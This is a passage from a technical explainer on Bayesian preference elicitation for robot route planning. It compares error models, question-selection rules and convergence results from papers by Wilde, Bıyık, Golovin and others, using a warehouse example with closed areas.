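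$$L(\Omega) = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } i \text{ is cheaper everywhere in } \Omega \\ 1-p & \text{if } j \text{ is cheaper everywhere in } \Omega \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if the line cuts through } \Omega \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the user's accuracy. If $i$ has the lower cost everywhere in the region, the operator picks it whenever the answer agrees with the cost function. If $j$ has the lower cost everywhere, the operator picks $i$ only when the answer contradicts the cost function. If the line cuts through the region, some weights in the region favour $i$ and others favour $j$, so the paper treats the two answers as equally likely.

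The answer "long over middle" supports weights for A of at least 2. The long route's region lies entirely on that side of 2, and the middle route's region lies entirely on the other. The direct route's region covers both sides, since the weight for A runs from 0 to 4 there. With $p = 0.8$, the likelihoods are 0.8 for long, 0.2 for middle and 0.5 for direct.

Bayes' rule then combines the answers. The learner starts with a prior belief $\mathbb{P}(\Omega)$ in each region, multiplies it by the likelihood of every answer so far, and divides by the total so that the beliefs add up to 1:

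$$\mathbb{P}(\Omega \mid \text{answers}) = \frac{\mathbb{P}(\Omega)\, L_1(\Omega)\, L_2(\Omega)\cdots L_n(\Omega)}{\sum_{\Omega'} \mathbb{P}(\Omega')\, L_1(\Omega')\, L_2(\Omega')\cdots L_n(\Omega')}$$

The result is the posterior belief. The formulas also work if $p$ differs from pair to pair. Since the user's accuracy is unknown, the learner uses an estimate, $\hat{p}$. The next section covers how to choose this estimate.

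Assigning a likelihood of 0.5 to every straddling region is a simplification. Only a third of the direct route's region, by area, lies where A is at least 2. If all weights in the region were equally likely, the likelihood of "long over middle" would be 0.8 × ⅓ + 0.2 × ⅔ = 0.4. The paper avoids using areas because they don't correspond to the probability that a user prefers one route to another. This is sensible, since some of the areas depend on where the designer caps the weights. But the rule also discards information, because after "long over middle" the learner doesn't record that the answer fits only one part of the direct route's region.

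In return, the learner stores only one number per region instead of a probability distribution over all possible weights, which makes updates much faster. *Active Preference Elicitation by Bayesian Updating on Optimality Polyhedra* (Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard, 2019) also updates beliefs about sets of weights that share a best option, and covers ordered weighted averages as well as weighted sums.

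### The loop

Like the trusting learner, this learner starts with the route that breaks no rules, repeatedly asks the operator to choose between the current route and a new one, and keeps the one the operator prefers. But it first lists the equivalence regions, or a sample of them if the map is large, and updates its belief in every region before each question. It stops after a fixed number of questions.

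At the end, this learner returns the route whose region has the highest belief. The trusting learner stops when only one region is left, but here no belief reaches 1 if $\hat{p}$ is below 1, so the designer has to decide how many questions to ask.

Until then, the current route may differ from the one the learner considers most likely to be best. A single answer is enough to replace the current route, even if the learner still considers another route more likely than the new one.

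### Recovering from the answer during the closure

In the previous section, the operator picked the long route over the middle one while area A was closed, then picked the direct route over the long one on an ordinary day. The trusting learner settled on the direct route and stopped. Suppose a doubting learner with $\hat{p} = 0.8$ gets the same two answers, followed by three more on ordinary days. It starts with a belief of 1/3 in each route. (Its estimate is exactly right for middle against direct and slightly low for the other two pairs, where the accuracy is 85%.)

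The likelihoods and beliefs are in the order long, direct, middle.

| Answer | Supports | Likelihoods | Beliefs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long over middle (A closed) | A ≥ 2 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.53, 0.33, 0.13 |
| Direct over long | A + B ≤ 4 | 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.24, 0.61, 0.15 |
| Middle over direct | B ≥ 2 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Middle over long | A ≤ 2 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.13, 0.33, 0.53 |
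| Middle over direct | B ≥ 2 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.12, 0.12, 0.76 |

After two answers, the doubting learner also favours the direct route, and it would have returned the same wrong route as the trusting learner if its budget had ended there. But it still has a belief of 0.15 in the middle route and can compare it with the direct one.

The third answer completes a cycle, since the operator has now picked long over middle, direct over long and middle over direct. Each route has won once and lost once, so the beliefs are equal again. At least one of the three answers must be false, but the cycle doesn't show which. The next two answers favour the middle route and raise the belief in it to 0.76.

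The order of the five answers does not affect the final beliefs, because the formula only multiplies their likelihoods. The final beliefs do depend on the prior. If the learner had started with beliefs proportional to the areas of the regions, the long route would have begun at 72% and the middle route at 19%. The same five answers would then have raised the middle route to 60% and lowered the long route to 36%.

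If $\hat{p}$ is 1, the likelihoods become 1, 0 and 1/2, and a single answer can eliminate a region permanently. "Long over middle" reduces the belief in the middle route to 0, and "direct over long" does the same to the long route, which leaves the direct route with a belief of 1. A third answer, "middle over direct", would make all three beliefs 0, and the formula would divide 0 by 0. This corresponds to the trusting learner's empty feasible set.

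With this setting, the doubting learner behaves almost exactly like the trusting one, except that the trusting learner also tracks which part of a straddling region fits the answers. If the only two answers were "middle over direct" and "direct over middle", the trusting learner's feasible set would be empty. The doubting learner, using the region likelihoods at $\hat{p} = 1$, would assign the long route a belief of 1, because the line between middle and direct cuts through the long route's region and neither answer can eliminate it.

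### Many answers about the same two routes

With only two routes, each of which is equally likely to be the better one at the start, the posterior becomes a short formula. Suppose the operator has compared them $n$ times and picked the truly better one $k$ times. If the learner considers the hypothesis that this route is better, it counts $k$ accurate answers and $n-k$ inaccurate ones, so their joint likelihood is $\hat{p}^{\,k}(1-\hat{p})^{n-k}$. Under the opposite hypothesis, the exponents trade places. Dividing the true hypothesis's likelihood by the sum of the two gives the belief in the truth:

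$$\text{belief in the truth} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\dfrac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}}\right)^{n-2k}}$$

The exponent $n - 2k$ is the number of wrong answers minus the number of right ones. With $\hat{p} = 0.8$, the fraction in brackets is 4, so each right answer divides the odds against the truth by 4 and each wrong one multiplies them by 4. If 8 out of 10 answers are right, the exponent is −6, the odds against the truth are 1 to 4,096, and the belief in the truth is 0.9998.

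The learner's belief depends only on how many more right answers than wrong ones it receives. Six right answers out of six would give the same belief as 8 out of 10 or 53 out of 100. A person would probably infer from 53 out of 100 that the user's accuracy is well below 80%. This learner can't make that inference because $\hat{p}$ is fixed in advance, so it is as confident as it would be after six right answers out of six.

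The formula produces an equally strong belief when most of the answers are wrong. If only 2 of the 10 answers are right, the belief in the truth is 0.0002. A careless user who is right 80% of the time is very unlikely to give such answers, but an operator whom the robot asked mainly during unusual circumstances could easily give them.

### Why the belief converges

The paper also proves that, with enough informative answers, the learner's best estimate lies in the same region as the true weights with probability 1. The proof has three steps.

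When a user compares their best route with one other route, they pick the better one with probability $p$, which is above 1/2, so in the long run the right answers should outnumber the wrong ones. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an observed share strays far from its expected value. For $p = 0.8$, the probability that the right answers don't form a majority is at most 17% after 10 answers and about 0.01% after 50.

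As $n$ grows, the lead of the right answers grows without limit, so the exponent $n - 2k$ in the two-option formula falls without limit. Since $\hat{p}$ is also above 1/2, the fraction in brackets is greater than 1, and raising it to this exponent gives a value that approaches 0. The belief that the better route is better therefore approaches 1. This holds even if $\hat{p}$ doesn't equal $p$, though $\hat{p}$ affects how fast the belief moves.

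The last step of the proof applies the same argument to the best route's other competitors. Weights that give a route a lower cost than every alternative lie in that route's equivalence region. In the example, "middle beats direct" means that B is at least 2, and "middle beats long" means that A is at most 2. Together, these bounds define the middle route's region exactly, so a learner that becomes certain of both has found the right region.

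The result depends on three conditions, two of which the paper states. One is that the user's accuracy is above 1/2 for every pair of routes. At 1/2, the answers would contain no information. Below 1/2, more answers would make the learner more confident in the wrong route.

The paper also requires the learner to keep asking informative questions forever. For every region other than the true one, the learner must repeatedly compare the best route with some route for which that whole region lies on the losing side of the line. In the example, it must keep comparing the middle route with both the direct and the long route, but it doesn't need to compare direct with long. On a larger map, one comparison can provide evidence against many regions at once, so the learner doesn't need to compare the best route with every other route. The paper argues that its rule for choosing questions meets this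 requirement.

The remaining condition is that the answers are independent given the user's weights, so a false answer to one question doesn't make a false answer to the next any more or less likely. The paper doesn't list this condition, but multiplying the likelihoods of the answers to get the posterior requires it, and so does the standard form of Hoeffding's inequality. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009), which studies a similar learner, states explicitly that if the learner repeats a question, each response is an independent draw.

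The proof also has a gap in the step from pairs of routes to regions. It treats each pair separately, but the algorithm ranks regions by the product of their likelihoods, which includes the 1/2 for straddling regions. Suppose the operator is exactly 80% accurate on every pair and the learner knows this. In each round, the robot compares direct with long ten times, middle with direct once and middle with long once. If the rounds continue forever, the paper's conditions hold, yet the learner will settle on the direct route.

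This happens because the operator, whose weights are 1 and 2.5, prefers the direct route to the long one. Each answer favoring the direct route over the long one multiplies the belief in the direct route by 0.8 but the belief in the middle route by only 0.5, because the line cuts through the middle route's region. In a typical round, the ten comparisons between the direct and long routes multiply the direct route's odds against the middle route by about 7, and the other two divide them by only about 3. A learner that kept a separate belief for every pair of weights would avoid the problem, since weights of 1 and 2.5 predict these answers as well as any weights in the direct route's region.

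The gap is probably less serious in practice. Every comparison in the loop includes the current route, so once the operator has picked the middle route, the robot keeps comparing it with others until an answer replaces it. A run of ten comparisons between direct and long should therefore be rare. But convergence also depends on how the learner distributes its questions, which the stated conditions don't fully cover.

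### More questions for the same confidence

The trusting learner can become certain of the middle route after two answers that fit the ordinary-day weights, "direct over long" and "middle over direct". After the same two answers, the doubting learner assigns that route a probability of only 61%. If the robot then compares middle with long, with direct and with long again, and the operator picks middle each time, the probability rises to 76%, then 91%, and reaches 95% after five accurate answers in total.

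A false answer further increases the number of answers needed. In the calculation with the closure, five answers, one of them false, brought the belief in the middle route to 76%. Three accurate answers, one for each pair of routes, would have produced the same belief.

The two-option formula shows how the number of comparisons needed depends on the user's accuracy. Suppose a learner that knows this accuracy repeats one comparison until its belief in either route reaches 99%.

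| Accuracy | Lead needed | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 3 | 3.7 |
| 80% | 4 | 6.6 |
| 70% | 6 | 15 |
| 60% | 12 | 59 |

When the user's answers are less accurate, the learner has to ask more questions, for two reasons. Each answer is weaker evidence, so the learner needs a larger lead of right answers over wrong ones. The user also gives more wrong answers, so that lead grows more slowly. At 60% accuracy, it grows by an average of only one answer for every five questions.

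A simpler way to protect against false answers is to keep the trusting learner but ask each question several times and accept the majority answer. Nowak analyses this approach and bounds the number of repetitions needed. If a search has two questions and the user is right 80% of the time, the bound is 41 repetitions of each question for a 95% chance of the correct result. An exact calculation shows that 9 are enough, but this still means 18 answers instead of two. Majority voting also asks about a pair just as many times when the user always gives the same answer as when the answers are split.

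Nowak therefore prefers a weighted version, in which every hypothesis that agrees with an answer gains weight and every hypothesis that disagrees loses some. This is nearly the same update as in the 2019 paper, except that each of his hypotheses predicts a definite answer to every question, so there are no straddling cases. He proves that this method's probability of error falls exponentially with the number of questions, provided that the questions and hypotheses satisfy a geometric condition and the learner overestimates how often its user answers wrongly.

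Wilde and colleagues have no such result and say that their proof doesn't guarantee any speed of convergence. In a later paper, they add that convergence can be slow when every available question changes beliefs about only a few regions.

Fast convergence has been proved for simpler problems, such as noisy binary search. In that problem, the learner looks for a hidden number by asking whether it is above or below a chosen point, and each reply may be wrong. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* traces the version with a fixed error rate to Burnashev and Zigangirov.

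The same 2023 paper reports that Waeber, Frazier and Henderson studied a version in which the hidden number can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and showed that the Bayesian algorithm converges geometrically. A warehouse learner with one unknown weight would face almost the same problem, but a learner with dozens of rules could not search along a single line.

Allowing for wrong answers also takes more computation. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) describes Bayesian methods as computationally intensive to train and exact methods as unable to handle inconsistent answers. Tracking regions instead of individual weights reduces the computation.

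### Asking each question only once

The convergence result relies on repeating questions. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) presents a method that runs each test at most once, which the 2019 paper gives as the main difference between the two approaches. In one experiment, Golovin and colleagues used a faster approximation of this method to find which of four economic theories best described how a person chooses between lotteries. Each of the 11 participants compared 30 pairs of lotteries, much as the operator compares pairs of routes.

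The method turns a problem with false answers into one without them. Suppose the learner knows that exactly one answer will be false, but not which. For every test, it copies each hypothesis and flips the copy's predicted answer to that test. Each copy predicts every answer with certainty, so the learner can safely delete any copy that disagrees with an answer. It only needs to narrow the copies down to those of one hypothesis, not to a single copy.

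To choose its tests, the learner links every two copies that belong to different hypotheses. An answer cuts a link when it eliminates either copy. The learner picks the test it expects to cut the most links, giving more weight to links between probable copies. Golovin and colleagues call this algorithm EC², short for equivalence class edge cutting.

If exactly one answer is false and any two hypotheses differ on at least three tests, running every test identifies the right hypothesis. But the learner usually doesn't know how many answers are false. The three-route example also has only three comparisons, and many pairs of weights differ on just one of them. An operator with weights of 1 and 1.5 prefers the direct route to the middle one but otherwise gives the same answers as our operator. If each answer had a 20% chance of being false and the robot could ask each question only once, it would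 have only one answer to tell these two operators apart.

This limit is common when answers may be false. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) notes that a learner can't reduce its probability of error to zero even by running every test. Golovin and colleagues therefore aim to reach the decision the learner would make after running every test, while running as few tests as possible. They prove that the expected cost of EC² is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible strategy's.

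Jia, Navidi and colleagues (2023) report in *Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes* that the original factor relied on a flawed claim in another paper. Esfandiari and colleagues later proved a corrected factor, which is still logarithmic but also grows with the number of tests. EC²'s guarantee limits the number of questions but allows it to end with the wrong hypothesis, while the 2019 method aims to find the right region eventually, with no limit on how many questions this takes.

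EC² also allows correlated errors. Its noise model can include a hidden circumstance that changes several answers at once, such as a closure that reverses both "direct over long" and "middle over long". But the designer has to describe that circumstance and its probability in advance, and missing context is usually a problem because nobody has done so.

Repeating a question helps only if the error can change from one answer to the next. Jia and colleagues distinguish independent noise, where every repetition gives a new chance of a correct answer, from persistent noise, where repeating a test always produces the same outcome. When the noise is independent, a learner can remove most of the uncertainty by asking often enough.

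An operator's answers can fit either description. A misclick on Monday is little evidence about whether the operator will misclick on Tuesday. But if the robot asks about the middle and long routes five times while a crew is working in area A, the operator will pick the long route five times for the same reason. A doubting learner with $\hat{p} = 0.8$ that initially thought either route equally likely to be better would then be 99.9% sure that the long one is better. Asking about different pairs of routes wouldn't solve this, because the closure can affect every comparison in which only one route crosses A.

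## Choosing the error model and the questions

A doubting learner with $\hat{p} = 0.8$ uses an error rate of one answer in five, whether the two routes differ in cost by ten seconds or ten minutes. People probably make fewer mistakes when the difference is large, and many learners in robotics are built on that assumption. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, learned from comparisons how an autonomous car should drive. Wilde and colleagues describe the user model in that work as one where accuracy depends exponentially on the difference in cost. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use the same kind of model for a simulated car and for robots that throw and reach for objects.

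The choice of error model affects how much damage an answer from a closure can do. It also affects which questions the robot asks, because the robot looks for questions whose answers it expects to be informative.

### How far one answer can shift the odds

Under the cost-dependent model, the probability that the operator picks route $i$ over route $j$ is

$$\mathbb{P}(i \text{ over } j \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta D(w)}}$$

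Here $D(w)$ is the cost of $j$ minus the cost of $i$ at the weights $w$, so it is negative if those weights favour $j$. The parameter $\beta$ sets how quickly mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. At $\beta = 0$ the operator guesses at random, and at a very large $\beta$ the learner treats nearly every answer as correct.

Each answer multiplies the odds between two sets of weights by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to that answer. With constant accuracy, both probabilities are between $1-\hat{p}$ and $\hat{p}$, so the ratio can't exceed $\hat{p}/(1-\hat{p})$, which is 4 at $\hat{p} = 0.8$. With the cost-dependent model, if one set of weights favours the chosen route by $D$ minutes and the other favours the rejected route by $D$ minutes, the ratio is $e^{\beta D}$, which grows without limit as $D$ increases.

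Suppose the robot gets a longer task, in which driving through area A takes 10 minutes and driving around it takes 19. At the operator's ordinary weight of 1, the crossing has a cost of 11 minutes, which is 8 less than the detour. At a weight of 17, its cost would be 27 minutes, which is 8 more than the detour. Today a crew is working in A, so the operator picks the detour. This answer multiplies the odds of the false weight against the true one by 4 with $\hat{p} = 0.8$, and by $e^8$, or nearly 3,000, with $\beta = 1$.

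| Gap in minutes, for one set of weights and against the other | Constant accuracy, 0.8 | Cost-dependent, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 55 |
| 8 | 4 | 2,981 |

When the cost gap is below about 1.4 minutes, the cost-dependent learner is more cautious than the constant-accuracy one. In the original three-route example, the operator's ordinary weights favour the middle route over the long one by only a minute. If the closure makes the operator pick the long route, that answer can count against those weights by a factor of at most 3.7 ($1 + e$), slightly less than with constant accuracy. The serious damage comes from comparisons with a large cost gap, where the error model gives mistakes a low probability.

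### The case for using the gap

If the features are adequate, limiting the influence of each answer wastes information. An operator who follows the cost-dependent model with $\beta = 1$ picks the wrong route about once in 3,000 comparisons at a gap of 8 minutes, so a single answer should be almost conclusive. A learner with $\hat{p} = 0.8$ would need six agreeing answers to reach similar odds. The learner also overrates answers to close comparisons, treating them as 80% reliable even at a gap of half a minute, where the operator is right only 62% of the time.

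Wilde and colleagues acknowledge part of this drawback in the 2019 paper. They write that a model with constant accuracy may fail to use accurate feedback efficiently, because it assumes the same noise for every question.

The two models differ most when someone gives a surprising answer to an easy question. Under the cost-dependent model, a mistake on such a question is very unlikely, so the learner infers that the person has unusual weights. That inference is right if weights and carelessness are the only possible causes. But if the building also has closures, such an answer is the typical sign of a closure, and the learner should infer less about the weights. The constant-accuracy model has this effect without representing closures.

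A designer could also combine the two models. Suppose the learner assumes that the accuracy rises with the gap but never above 85%:

$$\mathbb{P}(i \text{ over } j \mid w) = 0.15 + \frac{0.7}{1 + e^{-\beta D(w)}}$$

The learner then treats close comparisons as unreliable, and no single answer can shift the odds by more than a factor of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. However, this model also requires an estimate of how often something outside the features overrides even a large gap.

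### Why β needs a unit

The exponent $\beta D$ has to be a pure number, so the unit of $\beta$ is the inverse of the unit of cost. In the warehouse, $\beta = 1$ means 1 per minute. If a designer switches to seconds and leaves $\beta$ at 1, a gap of half a minute becomes 30, and the model predicts one mistake in about ten trillion comparisons. The designer has to change $\beta$ to 1/60 per second to describe the same operator.

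Wilde and colleagues consider this dependence a major drawback of the cost-dependent model. A value of $\beta$ that gives sensible accuracies in one scenario may not do so in another. In their simulations, they had to tune it by hand for each scenario until the simulated user was right about 90% of the time. A constant accuracy of 0.9 means the same thing whether cost is measured in seconds, minutes or any other unit.

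Bıyık and colleagues set the scale by normalising each feature to have a variance of 1 when the robot acts at random. The choice between minutes and seconds then no longer matters, but the scale depends on the random behaviour that the designer generates. Normalising also doesn't measure how careful a particular person is. In an appendix, they suggest learning $\beta$ as a separate parameter, which could make the features easier to design.

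### Volume and information

The learner of Sadigh and colleagues asks the question that should remove the most volume, on average, from the space of possible weights. A doubting learner lowers the probability of weights instead of removing them. In the three-route example, comparing the middle and long routes splits the square of possible weights into 16 and 48 units, and comparing the direct and long routes splits it into 8 and 56. If every point in the square is equally likely and the answers are reliable, the first comparison removes 37.5% of the square on average and the second removes 22%. A robot that chooses questions this way, and whose current route is the long one, would therefore compare it with the middle route.

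Bıyık and colleagues prove that, when answers can be wrong, a question showing the same trajectory twice achieves the best possible volume removal score. The two answers are equally likely whatever the weights are, so each answer halves the unnormalised probability of every set of weights. This counts as a large reduction, although the relative probabilities of the weights haven't changed. In practice the search usually stops at some other question before it finds this useless one, but the questions it finds can still be hard to answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot that asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

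Their alternative is to maximise information gain. For a comparison, this is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain if it knew the weights:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. If the robot shows the same route twice, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is 0. Suppose instead that there are two equally likely sets of weights, which favor opposite routes by the same gap. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of half a minute yields about 0.04 bits, because the operator's answer would be hard to predict even if the robot knew the weights. A gap of 8 minutes yields 0.996 bits. Under this rule, the robot therefore tends to ask questions that are easy to answer according to the cost-dependent model.

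With a constant accuracy of 0.8, a comparison yields at most 0.28 bits of information, and a large gap between the options is no more informative than a small one.

To test the rule, Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 random users in each of four environments. The learner that chose questions to maximise information gain learned faster and received fewer wrong answers than the one that chose them to remove volume. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same advantage in simulations, including when users may answer "about equal".

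In the 2019 user study, 15 people answered questions about the simulated car and the throwing robot, and 12 about a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions of each kind in random order and rated the information-gain questions as easier. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the resulting behaviour. But before the comparisons, the researchers asked participants to rank the features so that their preferences would be consistent. This makes sense for comparing two ways of choosing questions, but it also encourages people to judge only by what is in the model, and an operator at work is not asked to rank the features first.

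### The 2019 simulations

The learner in the 2019 paper chooses the question with the largest expected reduction in total belief across the equivalence regions, measured before the beliefs are rescaled to add up to 1. It doesn't take volume into account. Wilde and colleagues compared these questions with questions chosen by volume, using the floor plan of a real industrial facility. They recruited people to draw the rules, producing specifications with 26, 41 and 52 rules, but simulated the users who answered the comparisons.

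In Experiment 1, the simulated user followed the cost-dependent model with an average accuracy of about 0.9. The researchers ran 180 trials of 30 questions each: 10 repetitions for every combination of three specifications, two pairs of start and goal, and three sets of true weights. They counted a trial as successful when the belief in the right region passed 0.5. This happened in 70% of trials with region questions and 40% with volume questions. With region questions, the median belief passed 0.5 at the 17th question and 0.9 after 21 questions. With volume questions, it stayed below 0.2 throughout. The researchers attribute the difference to the unequal sizes of the regions.

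The user in Experiment 2 had a constant accuracy. At 0.8, or one wrong answer in five, 30 questions were usually too few. Region questions succeeded in 42% of trials and volume questions in 20%. At 0.9, the paper reports that the belief reached 0.6 in 80% of trials with region questions, but reached 0.5 in fewer than 45% with volume questions. The paper also reports that both methods did worse than in the first experiment, which is hard to reconcile with these percentages, so they are best treated as approximate. Both experiments show a clear advantage for region questions and a clear effect of accuracy.

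Experiment 3 tested what happens when the learner is mistaken about the user's accuracy. The true accuracy was 0.7 or 0.85, and the estimate $\hat{p}$ was correct, 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. Over 20 questions, the errors in $\hat{p}$ made very little difference.

The five answers in the previous section's example show why. With $\hat{p} = 0.8$, the belief in the middle route ended at 76%. It would have ended at 62% with 0.7 and at 89% with 0.9, so the robot would have taken the same route each time. If every question concerns the same two routes, any $\hat{p}$ above one half gives the same leading route. With more routes, $\hat{p}$ can affect which one leads, because it changes how strongly an answer counts relative to the ½ for straddling regions. The experiment also didn't include estimates close to 1, where the learner begins to behave like a trusting learner.

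These results support the claim that the learner tolerates random errors and a moderately wrong $\hat{p}$. They don't show the paper's other claim, that it tolerates missing context, because every wrong answer came from a random draw. The limit on a single answer's influence applies to every kind of error. But the effect of a series of answers also depends on which comparisons the context affects and how long the context lasts, and the simulations varied neither.

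### Maximum-regret questions

A region question treats every wrong route as equally bad. But a robot that takes a route costing 1% more than the best one has hardly failed, while one that takes a route costing twice as much has. In their 2020 paper on maximum regret, Wilde and colleagues take this difference into account. Suppose route $P$ is best for one set of weights, but the user has other weights, $w^Q$, for which route $Q$ is best. The regret is the cost of $P$ at the user's weights, relative to the cost of the best route:

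$$r(w^P, w^Q) = \frac{C(P, w^Q)}{C(Q, w^Q)}$$

The learner adds the regret in both directions and multiplies the sum by the probabilities it assigns to the two sets of weights. It then shows the pair of routes with the highest result. This favors pairs in which both routes are plausible and mistaking one for the other would cause high regret.

In the three-route example, if every pair of weights in the square is equally likely, the highest sum is 4.5 for direct and long, 3.5 for direct and middle, and 3.1 for middle and long. For direct and long, the direct route costs 20 instead of 8 if both weights are 8, and the long route costs 8 instead of 4 if both are 0. The robot would therefore start by comparing direct and long, the pair a volume-removing robot would rank last. The trusting learner also found the middle route more often when it started with this pair, though one small example can't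 establish a general advantage.

### Path error and weight error

The 2020 paper also argues for a different measure of success. Many earlier studies had judged a learner by how closely its estimated weights point in the same direction as the true ones. Wilde and colleagues convert this into a weight error between 0 and 1, based on the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights. Their preferred measure is path error, the share by which the learned route costs more than the best route at the user's true weights:

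$$\text{path error} = \frac{C(P_{\text{learned}}, w^{\text{user}})}{C(P_{\text{best}}, w^{\text{user}})} - 1$$

An estimate can have a lower weight error than another but a higher path error. For the operator with weights of 1 for A and 2.5 for B, with travel time counted as a third weight of 1, an estimate of 0.2 for A and 7 for B has a weight error of 0.040. It still selects the middle route, so the path error is zero. An estimate of 1 for A and 1.9 for B has a weight error of only 0.004, but it selects the direct route, which has a cost of 7.5 instead of 7, a path error of about 7%.

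Wilde and colleagues compared regret questions with the information-gain rule of Bıyık and colleagues, which they call Entropy. They ran 200 trials of 10 questions on each of three problems. On the original driving task, which has four features, information gain gave a lower weight error, but the two methods ended with about the same path error. On a version with more features, the median path error was close to 0 after eight regret questions, but still about 0.05 after ten information-gain questions.

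The third problem, which resembles the warehouse, has a mobile robot and 18 marked areas. Both methods estimated the weights equally badly, but nearly all the trials using regret found the best route after five questions. With information gain, the average path error was still about 0.15 after eight questions.

The simulated users in all three problems followed the cost-dependent model, but the regret learner assumed a constant accuracy of 0.85. Its strong results therefore show that a learner can do well with an inaccurate error model. But in the mobile robot problem, the choice of error model hardly mattered, because the simulated users answered correctly about 99% of the time. At that rate, nine out of ten trials contain no wrong answers.

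Regret questions were also easier to answer on the driving tasks. The simulated user's average chance of answering correctly was 94% with regret and 84% with information gain on the original version, and 96% and 92% on the extended one. Two routes that would cause high regret if confused usually differ a lot in cost, so the regret rule tends to produce easier questions even though it doesn't select for ease.

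A low path error on one task doesn't guarantee a good route on the next. On the original driving task, path error in training predicted path error in new traffic situations well, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.28 for weight error. On the problem with marked areas, neither error predicted results for new start and goal points. The paper attributes this to the features being local. What the robot learns about the areas on one route may not help with a route through other areas. The same should be true of a warehouse.

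### Easy questions and closed areas

Missing context is less likely to change a person's answer when the gap between the options is large. The night shift reverses only close comparisons, so a robot that asks about routes that differ by 8 minutes will usually get the same answer by day and by night.

A closure can still reverse the answer, however large the gap. The cost-dependent learner then makes the largest possible shift in its beliefs, and repeating the question would be expected to give it little information. In the longer task, suppose this learner initially assigns equal probability to weights of 1 and 17 for A. The expected information from the comparison is 0.996 bits before the first answer, but only 0.004 bits after the operator picks the detour during the closure. For a learner with $\hat{p} = 0.8$, it falls from 0.28 to 0.18 bits, so the question is still worth asking again.

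If the robot repeated the comparison on an ordinary day, the second answer would cancel the first under either model. But Bıyık and colleagues' learner stops asking once no available question is worth its cost. With only these two weights to consider, a cost-dependent learner could easily stop right after the closure.

More questions don't always solve the problem. Suppose the robot learns about A from two comparisons, middle against long and the crossing against the detour in the longer task. It asks the second three times as often, and A is closed for 15% of all questions. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the weight on A that best fits the answers is about 2.4. That is above 2, so the robot will take the long route instead of the middle one, even though the operator's answers match the ordinary weights 85% of the time on both comparisons. The many ordinary answers favouring the crossing hardly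 affect the estimate, because the model already gives them a probability near 1, but each choice of the detour during a closure raises it. A learner that estimates the same weight but assumes a constant accuracy of 0.8 would correctly conclude that the weight is below 2.

Large gaps and a limited influence therefore complement each other. Large gaps prevent small changes in the weights from reversing answers, and limiting each answer's influence reduces the harm when a prohibition reverses one anyway. The regret learner of 2020 combines them. It assumes an accuracy of 0.85, so no answer can shift the odds by more than a factor of about 5.7. Wilde and colleagues chose this design for other reasons and didn't test it on users with missing context, so this advantage is an inference from the formulas.

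### A wrong estimate of reliability

The parameter $\beta$ is sometimes called a rationality coefficient. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that overestimating $\beta$ did more harm than underestimating it in simulated grid worlds. They also proved results that help explain why. If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function is among those that best explain the answers at any value of $\beta$, so a value that is too low needn't lead the learner away from it. But if the person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as $\beta$ rises.

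In the longer task, the detour during the closure counts against the true weight by a factor of 7 at $\beta = 0.25$, nearly 3,000 at $\beta = 1$ and about 9 million at $\beta = 2$. Overestimating a constant accuracy is also risky, but the factor grows more slowly, from 4 at $\hat{p} = 0.8$ to 19 at 0.95 and 99 at 0.99.

A low estimate of $\beta$ is also a problem because it makes the learner ask more questions than necessary. Ghosal and colleagues found that it can also lead a robot to request the wrong kind of input. When their robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons, and people were much more reliable in comparisons, a default value of $\beta$ caused it to underrate the comparisons.

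The researchers prefer to measure $\beta$ first. In a calibration phase, they give a person a known reward function, ask for feedback according to it, and fit $\beta$ to that feedback. In simulations, fitting $\beta$ improved learning even when the simulated person had some systematic biases, such as short-sightedness. It didn't help when the simulated person had an optimism bias, overestimating the chance of good outcomes. In a study with seven participants, fitting $\beta$ helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult on purpose. It made little difference for comparisons, because people answered them almost perfectly.

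This kind of calibration could backfire in the warehouse. If the robot's designer tells an operator to assume weights of 1 and 2.5 and then asks for comparisons, the operator has no reason to think about closures or night shifts. The measured $\beta$ would reflect only carelessness, and would be too high for the operator's real answers. The near-perfect comparisons in the study might then be a poor guide to how well the cost function predicts the same people at work. (A later section covers learners that estimate a separate confidence from how well each input fits the model.)

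How much an inaccurate user model matters depends on the kind of inaccuracy. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study this for demonstrations in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They prove that a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the model and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. But this requires the person to deviate from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most proportional to the average gap between the model and the person. In their experiments, which included a video game with 10 human demonstrators, better models of the person consistently led to smaller errors in the inferred reward.

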